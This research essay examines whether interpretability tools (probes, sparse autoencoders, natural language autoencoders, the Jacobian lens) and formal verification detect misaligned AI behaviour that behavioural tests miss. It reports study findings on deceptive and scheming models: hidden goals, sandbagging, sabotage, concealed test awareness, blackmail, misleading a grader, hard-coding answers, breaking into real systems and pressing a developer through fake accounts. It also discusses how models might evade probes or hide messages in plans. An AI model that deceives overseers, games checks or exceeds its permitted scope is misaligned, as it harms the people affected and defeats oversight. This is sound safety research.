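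All of these difficulties raise the question of what it means for a model to believe something. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behavior. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they can guess what it wants, such as food, safety or mates. They are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of a language model, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues' definition makes behavior part of what belief means, so reading activations could not by itself settle whether a model believes something. Philosophers who think a belief is a particular internal structure would disagree.

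The available workarounds help only partly. Examples of a model saying something it knows is false are easier to collect than examples of deceptive intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model knew. Labels based on the chain of thought are usually clear when a model writes out its intention to deceive, but they count all unwritten deception as honest. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, lists four ways to measure strategic deception: changing the incentives, reading the chain of thought, comparing stated intentions with later actions, and probing internal representations. The first three use what the model writes or does, so they are the obvious standards for checking the fourth.

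Smith and colleagues say a probe trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody can currently demonstrate that it does. They add that much of this problem affects methods that don't use a model's internals, such as asking the model whether it just lied. Behavioral tests for deception and white-box detectors therefore depend on the same uncertain labels, and a labeling error could make both look reliable.

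### Evidence that people would act on

Even an accurate detector might change little without supporting behavioral evidence. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (April 2025), Ryan Greenblatt imagines using a well-supported method to find, from a model's internals, that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People cannot see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt doubts that a company would withdraw the model on that basis. He is equally doubtful that it would do so because a deception probe fires more often when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks evidence can justify an expensive response only if it rests at least partly on behavior that many people can understand.

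White-box methods still have several uses. They can help find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, though enough searching might make almost any model look bad. Developers can use a detector to test remedies for misalignment. Employees who trust the detector can tighten safeguards, and a company could commit in advance to act on certain readings.

Greenblatt is predicting how people will react, and he offers no data for it. He thinks it might be enough to convince them if the malign reasoning that a method reads from the model also predicts what the model does. A detector with a long record of correct predictions could therefore earn trust even when the model's behavior shows nothing wrong, much as doctors act on a blood test before symptoms appear. Until a detector has such a record, people will probably ignore it in exactly the cases that behavioral tests miss, so in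 practice the two methods will fail together even if they work very differently.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

One large interpretability team has made behavioral checks its policy. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs were useful for the practical task of recognizing users with harmful intentions. They expected a probe using only a few interpretable features to pick up fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

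The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. The second set contained new jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) and new kinds of harmless request that quoted harmful text. The ordinary probe was almost perfect on both sets. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help clean the data, for example by revealing that only the harmless prompts contained questions. After this and similar disappointments at other groups, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

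Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments that the experiment did not really test SAEs, because even a perfect breakdown of the activations into concepts might not give a classifier that copes better with new data. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on many results, and that good SAEs should not have left such a large gap. Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier hardly counts as interpretability, since nobody has to understand the direction it finds. If so, the team's result favored a method that gets all its meaning from labels over one meant to discover a model's concepts without them. The label-based method may be the right choice for a monitor, but it is less independent of behavioral testing.

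*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, sets out a new approach by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Complete reverse-engineering of networks still seemed far out of reach, so the paper recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress on a proxy task, a concrete problem they can study in current models. It also recommends trying simple methods first, including plain prompting. The team itself tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea shows promise. Findings have to pass a test that is not phrased purely in interpretability terms. For example, it is weak evidence that a feature looks as though it represents evaluation awareness, and better evidence that steering with a direction taken from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. The team wrote that it no longer considers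 white-box methods inherently more rigorous. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

In the team's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This white-box intervention improved the tests, but the results still depended on measuring the model's behavior.

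Some proxy tasks come much closer to testing understanding. In one, a team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who do not know the goal try to discover it. The DeepMind team also warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions. A critical post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that a field cannot pursue both understanding and a performance metric, because work on the metric will displace work on understanding. DeepMind would presumably reply that, without such a metric, its researchers spent much of 2024 improving SAEs without learning whether they were useful. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers now work on the approach.

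### Checks that rely less on behavior

Causal interventions are one answer to the worry about circular checks. If steering along a direction changes the model's output as researchers predicted, the model probably uses the information there and does not merely contain it. The evidence is still an output, but researchers don't have to rely on the model's description of itself. They compare its replies with and without a change they make to its activations. To mislead them, a model would have to keep control of its output during the intervention, which seems harder than giving a false answer.

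The main difficulty, as with representation engineering, is that unrelated side effects can also change the output, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their features with randomly chosen ones. Even a successful intervention can be hard to interpret. The Anthropic researchers found several directions that completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone. Either those directions had removed only the mentions of the test, or recognizing the test had never been the reason the model didn't blackmail anyone.

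Another answer is to find structure without behavioral labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues searched for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. But other properties also fit this pattern, such as what a particular character would assert, and someone still needs a label to decide which end of the direction means "true".

SAEs have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of the four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore do well on its own objective and still find the wrong features, so researchers need an outside check. The known features provided one in this experiment, but nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

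Marks makes a more specific case for working without labels. Suppose a model has one mechanism that reports its own beliefs and another that reports the human's. Where the two agree, their replies can't be used to tell them apart, but a person who could recognize the mechanisms from their features might be able to remove the one that reports the human's beliefs. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used features to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without any data that isolated gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also did well on this task, so the task was easier than they had thought. Another commenter doubted that the situation would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

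### When a calibrated probe works elsewhere

The strongest reply is that probes, although they depend on behavioral labels, might work beyond the cases they were calibrated on, as a thermometer calibrated in one room works in another. A probe calibrated on obvious lies might detect lies that can't be identified from the text, and its errors on those lies need not resemble the errors of a behavioral test.

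Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 152,980 conversations, labeled mainly by whether the final reply contradicted something established earlier. They then tested the probes on two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it, so the text did not reveal which one did. With the written reasoning removed, their most flexible probe distinguished the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). Cooney and colleagues had found that earlier kinds of probe performed close to chance on organisms from the same collection.

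The result is good evidence that calibration can transfer, but two details limit what it shows about white-box methods. At the median across eight organisms, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and to denying the lie worked about as well as the probe. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor had already spotted in the chain of thought, although the probe had no access to that reasoning.

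For a probe trained on one kind of lie to detect another, the labels in its training data must separate lying from whatever usually goes with it, as Jayabahu's game shows. The new kind of lie must also involve some of the same internal processes as the old kind. Smith and colleagues note that a chess program can regularly play a certain tactic without any component that represents it, because each move comes out of a search. Deception could likewise have no internal process in common from one case to the next. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate linear directions that encode deception, depending on the model. A probe trained on one kind of lie may therefore rely on directions that another kind doesn't use, though a probe trained on more kinds of lie would also have more directions to use.

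Both a probe's ranking and its cutoff have to transfer. On the organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained, one older probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies (AUROC 0.75), but its accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, when the cutoff was set on ordinary conversations.

The model must also hold the relevant belief when the probe is applied. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. Their probe flagged the model's denials of this goal to business customers but missed nearly all of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, the probe was correct, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would still have missed the danger.

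They give a similar explanation for their one clear failure, a model organism trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. They think it did not believe it had that goal when asked, and the probe did work once the conversation included an example of the bad performance. This explanation is plausible, and they checked it with a second white-box tool. Still, when a probe disagrees with a label based on indirect evidence, it is hard to say which is wrong.

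Finally, the model must not have learned to change the probe's reading. Training that rewards a model for evading a probe could teach it to represent its lies differently, and the original calibration would then no longer apply. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their model organisms against the detectors, and they consider doing so an important next step.

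## Whether interpretability catches what behavioral tests miss

A developer who already runs behavioral tests benefits from a white-box method mainly when it finds flaws those tests miss. The key measure is the conditional detection rate, the share of those missed flaws that the white-box method finds. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20% of all flaws and a white-box method misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 10% of all flaws go undetected. If the white-box method instead misses 90% of the flaws that behavioral tests miss, 18% go undetected.

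| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests miss | 20% | 20% |
| White-box method misses | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional detection rate | 50% | 10% |
| Both miss | 10% | 18% |

The white-box method finds half of all flaws in both columns, so its overall score does not show which column a developer is in.

The rate at which interpretability catches flaws that behavioral tests miss means little without a count of false alarms, since a method that flags every model would catch all of them. The rate also depends on how thorough the behavioral tests were. A week of systematic prompting may reveal a flaw that an hour of chatting missed. A white-box method that finds such a flaw saves some work, but more behavioral testing could have found it too.

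To measure the rate, researchers need flaws that they know about from some other source, so most of the evidence comes from model organisms.

### Flaws that researchers planted

The best-known auditing game is in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to discover it.

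Three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that didn't was the only team without access to the training data. One researcher on the fastest team needed 90 minutes. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one for reward-model biases, which led to the incriminating documents. The researchers later found that semantic search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well, so the team's success isn't clear evidence that SAEs can read hidden knowledge out of a model.

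The SAE did better than searching the training data when the auditor had only a symptom to start from, such as a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching with the recipe returned other recipes. The features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. Access to the training data, a source of evidence separate from both behavior and activations, seems to have mattered most.

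In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most replies. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The team planted each behavior by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, one of which worked better.

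An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model. In one setup it could only chat, and in twelve others it also had one tool. It tried each setup 16 times per model and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's outputs. In each, a second AI wrote many varied prompts for the model. Depending on the tool, the model then continued raw text (58.0% success), wrote the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), or continued an answer the tool had started (51.6%). The white-box tools included SAEs, steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

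A single case can make white-box tools look decisive if they are compared only with chat. One model argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. Chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs, SAEs in 8, activation oracles in 14, and two of the black-box tools in 15 each.

Dividing the gain in successful runs by the share of runs that failed with chat alone gives an estimate of the conditional detection rate in these results.

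| Models | Added tool | Chat alone | With the tool | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents, weaker concealment | White-box, average of five | 40.2% | 46.9% | 11% |
| Trained on documents, weaker concealment | Raw text with varied prompts | 40.2% | 86.6% | 78% |
| All 56 | Raw text with varied prompts | 35.5% | 58.0% | 35% |
| All 56 | Steering toward honesty | 35.5% | 22.3% | Less than zero |

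These figures reflect both the benefits and the harms of using a tool. The investigator had a fixed amount of text for each run, and a tool could draw it away from questions that would have worked. For example, steering models toward honesty often made them report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Both the white-box and black-box tools did best on the models trained on documents, shown in the first row. The white-box tools made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations with weaker concealment, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on models with stronger concealment. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The covariance in Littlewood and Strigini's formula looks positive, because the models that were hard for one kind of tool were mostly hard for the other.

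This may be partly because both kinds of tool can only examine a model on inputs an auditor supplies. The SAE and activation-oracle tools read activations from 50 general questions. The model that favors Anthropic researchers presumably does nothing unusual on those questions, and none of the white-box tools helped expose it. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had planted the behavior.

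Behavioral tests alone can also provide some diversity. Petri, an automated tool that acts out test scenarios, did slightly worse than chat overall but had different strengths. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat.

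Defenders of interpretability can fairly answer that AuditBench's results depend partly on the investigator's skill. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE surfaced features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator never formed the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might have formed it. The benchmark also gave the investigator one extra tool at a time, so it doesn't show what a white-box tool would add to the best black-box one. On the other hand, narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces in a small and readable part of the network, which may make planted flaws easier for white-box tools to find than flaws that arise on their own.

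A more basic limitation is that Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed each behavior was present by showing that it appeared in the model's replies to suitable prompts. Someone who knew what to look for could therefore find every flaw in the benchmark through behavior alone. The benchmark leaves out flaws that can't be found this way, which are the ones where white-box methods have their clearest use. It also contains no harmless models, so it does not measure false alarms.

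Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, comes closer to the missing case. A wrong answer can look the same whether the model is hiding an ability or lacks it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours with behavioral methods and probes, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models, it had classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

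AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* calls black-box methods largely ineffective and white-box ones promising but fragile. Probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditing team found them hard to trust. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (counting a practice round) and one auditing team are too few to estimate detection rates.

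AuditBench and the sandbagging game rank the two kinds of method in opposite orders, possibly because they involve different types of flaw. A hidden opinion shows in the output once somebody finds the right prompt, so more and better prompting helps. But a sandbagging model may still answer wrongly when given the right prompt.

How much behavioral tests miss also depends on who reads the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, but its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The transcripts contained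 evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the auditor summarized thousands of them. If a white-box tool had caught those two, it would have seemed to find flaws that behavior could not reveal.

### Natural language autoencoders

One newer white-box method has produced both a result on a planted flaw and the best evidence about production models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

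‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The training uses no labels for what the activation means, so it depends less on behavior than a deception probe's training does. However, the researchers first trained both copies on another model's summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation, as the sanity checks on SAEs also showed. NLA texts often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the input. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and a point that recurs across neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. These patterns come from checking statements about the input, and nobody can check statements about a model's reasoning in the same way.

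Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later audit of the model that secretly tries to please reward models, this time by an automated auditor. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor found the model's underlying motive in 12–15% of runs. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The rate with an NLA is modest, but the fourth human team failed in 2025 because it similarly lacked training data.

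The setup may have slightly favored the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs from a later layer did not mention the hidden motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. After comparing the grader's verdicts with their own on 22 reports, the researchers also changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. That change seems reasonable, but it favors the tool they were testing. When the auditor could search only the part of the data that contained the made-up documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA did not help.

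### Tests that a model recognizes without saying so

White-box methods might also help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which could spoil many behavioral tests at once. Developers can look for signs of this recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, a production model, on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, used the NLA to explain the activations at those tokens, and counted the response as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the explanations. Two of the researchers labeled 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

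By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic reports NLA-detected awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the figure was below 1%. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, both about designing evaluations.

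No one can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should alter such a belief and checked whether the NLA's reading changed accordingly.

| Comparison | Expected change in awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | Higher on evaluations | Higher on most evaluations |
| Steering toward or away from "this is a test" | Up or down to match | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
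| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Down | Lower or unchanged on all eleven evaluations |

One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Several of the reductions from rewriting were small enough to be due to chance, but the three results together make it hard to dismiss the readings as noise.

The readings are not probabilities, so 20% does not mean that the model thought it was in a test 20% of the time. Sampling more than 50 tokens could produce a higher number. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA found less test awareness than the model expressed in its own words, apparently because the samples rarely included the few sentences that mentioned a test. Each method therefore caught cases that the other missed, which is what a developer would want from two detectors.

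Testers can also ask the model whether it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's finding that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. So a behavioral test can also reveal some unspoken awareness if the tester asks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. Asking can prompt the model to combine clues that it had not put together while working, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly. The second reason matters more for independence, although the Opus 4.6 results don't test it.

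Detecting that a model recognizes a test shows that the result may be unreliable, but not what the model would have done if it had thought the situation was real. Researchers can try to find out by suppressing that recognition and rerunning the test. The experiment that did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the clearest case of a white-box method exposing bad behavior that ordinary tests had missed in a production model.

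Anthropic's researchers reported a similar result in mid-2026 with a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later. At each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation h would alter the activations at the final layer, and averaged the answer over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix J per layer. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary by

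softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words. The averaging separates concepts that the model is ready to talk about in many contexts from words that it happens to be about to write.

During alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", though the model's output contained nothing of the kind. Removing those representations sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. The researchers also tested the lens on two models with planted flaws. It showed "reward" and "bias" for the one that tries to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for the one disposed to write malicious code.

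The researchers stress that the lens covers only part of what a model does. Most of a model's features lie outside that part, and with the representations it reads suppressed, the model can still write fluently, understand its input and draw many routine inferences. The basic version is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token. The lens might miss a flaw that works like a habit, without the model representing it in terms it could put into words. Such a habit could still be obvious from behavior, but if it needed a rare trigger, both the lens and the behavioral tests could miss it.

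Outside reactions were mixed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward, computationally light improvement on an older tool, the logit lens, but notes that it finds concepts without explaining how the model computes them. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in a larger one. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the failure may be weak evidence about the models Anthropic studied, but it is a reason not to assume that the lens works on every network.

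### Flaws that nobody planted

In the published cases from production models, white-box tools have more often explained a flaw that was already visible than found a new one. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. An NLA showed that the model internally represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, which led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. In another case, automated behavioral tests caught Opus 4.6 ignoring a calculator that the testers had rigged to give a wrong answer. The NLA suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result.

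A case from Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a discovery. In a training task whose instructions prohibited macros, the model used one anyway and set a variable stating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead the grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader. A careful reader of the script could have seen the false statement but would have had to guess the reason for it.

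Some AuditBench models had a flaw that the team had not planted. After finishing their answers, they went on to write the user's next message. An AI grader reading the investigation transcripts flagged this, and a closer check found it in about a fifth of them. The team traced the problem to errors in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. The results therefore differ slightly from those in the first account by Sheshadri and colleagues, from March 2026, which put the success rate of plain chat at about 37%. The team found this data error, which was much like the one behind the Russian replies, by starting from the models' output.

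The most serious incidents of 2026 were also found by examining models' behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that the search had left out. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

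AISI discovered a further incident in its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have recognized the test.

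The newer models' outputs alone cannot settle the disagreement, because better training and recognition of the test would both produce the same good behavior. A white-box experiment could help. Researchers could suppress the newer models' recognition of the test, as with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the bad behavior returned. If it did not, that would be some evidence for better training, provided that the intervention had removed the recognition itself and not just the models' mention of it.

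Researchers cannot use these cases to estimate a conditional detection rate for production models. Incidents usually become known because somebody sees what a model did, so a list of known incidents favors behavioral detection over interpretability. The list also omits flaws that neither method has found. With planted flaws, researchers know how many there are but not how closely they resemble flaws that arise in ordinary training.

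Developers still have to judge how likely undiscovered flaws are. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that it is very unlikely that one of its models is severely misaligned throughout without anyone having noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. This would most directly affect the alignment assessment, but it could also affect the experience with earlier models, which Anthropic tested in similar ways.

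The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

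If reassurance comes mainly from models' limited capability, it will weaken as they improve unless detection improves too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that it believed this or acted on it, but when nearly every run includes the suspicion, a detector for evaluation awareness no longer helps testers choose which runs to trust. They would have to make the tests more realistic or suppress the suspicion, and then check that doing so had worked.

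## Formal verification and the world model it has to trust

A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends. That would matter less under formal verification, because people would check a proof about the AI's plan without having to know what the AI wanted. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the world, and somebody has to check that the description is accurate. Outside a few well-understood domains, the available ways to do this rely heavily on mainstream methods.

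### What a proof establishes

The design that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has three parts. A world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns the probabilities of what could happen next. A specification φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy π, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, when it runs in m. That number could be the probability that somebody gets hurt. A verifier then calculates the number or proves a bound on it, such as

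φ(π, m) ≤ δ

The formula has no term for the real world, so the proof establishes only that if the world behaves as m describes, the chance of harm is at most δ. Dalrymple and colleagues separately require m to cover every effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. A proof within m can't show that m meets these requirements.

Engineers can prove some properties of a network without a world model. For example, they can prove that small changes to an image never change how a network labels it, because this property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Harm to people happens outside the network, so a proof about harm needs some model of how the network's outputs affect the world.

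A gatekeeper is a system that lets a powerful AI affect the world only through outputs that come with a valid proof. It would work roughly like this:

1. The AI receives a task, a specification and a world model.
2. It proposes a plan, a program or a trained controller, along with a proof that the proposal meets the specification.
3. A small program checks every step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise the gatekeeper blocks it.

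A proof can be very hard to find, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. While the system runs, a monitor compares observations with the world model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup system if they disagree.

A plan could meet the specification and still contain a hidden message to the people who read it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If a problem has several acceptable solutions, the designers could instead limit how much information the choice among them can carry.

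### How model error weakens the guarantee

Suppose the verifier has proved that the probability of harm over H steps is at most δ. Suppose also that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any event at the next step differs from the true probability by at most ε (that is, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ε).

Imagine running the real world and the model side by side from the same starting state. A standard result in probability theory, the coupling lemma, lets us pair their random outcomes so that the two next states are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. While the two runs remain identical, the policy sees the same things in both and can take the same actions. They therefore stay identical through all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. If harm occurs in the real run, either it also occurs in the model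 run or the two have separated by then, so

P(real harm) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ δ + Hε

A proof can therefore promise a very low risk while a small modeling error allows a much higher one.

| Steps | Model error per step | Proved bound | Bound in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.100001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

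In the first row, a proved risk of one in a million becomes about one in ten. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler version of this calculation in a footnote, where a plan proved safe over n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

This worst case occurs only if every departure from the model leads to harm. If one in a thousand did, the extra risk in the first row would be about one in ten thousand. But a capable planner makes the worst case more likely. It searches for plans that look good in the model, and some of those will look good only because the model is wrong about them. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The error also has to stay below ε in every situation the plan leads to, whereas a test on recorded data measures the average error in past situations.

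Nobody could establish the error in the last row by observation alone. To be 95% confident that an event has a probability below one in a billion, someone would need to observe the same situation about three billion independent times without the event occurring. Such accuracy has to come from theory, as it does when engineers rely on well-tested physics or on the definition of a programming language.

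One proposed remedy is to verify the system for a short period, then verify it again before it continues. With ε = 0.0001, ten steps add at most 0.001 to the risk. A hundred such periods in a row can still add up to 0.1 unless a monitor catches errors between them, so the monitor matters more than the shorter period. Ammann describes a black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next couple of steps. This works if departures from the model become visible while there is time to recover, but it doesn't help with harm that is immediate or that no sensor measures.

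A second remedy is to make the model vaguer. It might predict only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, rather than an exact temperature. More generally, m can return a set of probability distributions, and the verifier has to prove the bound for all of them. If the set always contains the true distribution, the proved bound needs no correction. Engineers call such a set a sound over-approximation. But if the designers included everything within ε of their best prediction, the verifier would have to allow for the same errors as before, and in the worst case it could prove no bound lower than about one in ten. The stated bound would now account for those errors, but to lower it the designers would need to know which errors cannot happen.

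### Who vouches for the world model

Experts can write a world model by hand, a neural network can learn one from data, or an AI can draft one for people to review.

| Origin of the world model | Main reasons to trust it | Mainstream method involved |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write it | Established science, measurements, review by other experts | None needed |
| A neural network learns it | Accurate predictions on new data | Behavioral testing |
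| An AI drafts it and people review it | The AI's reliability, the reviewers' ability to find mistakes | Training on feedback, human judgment of AI output |

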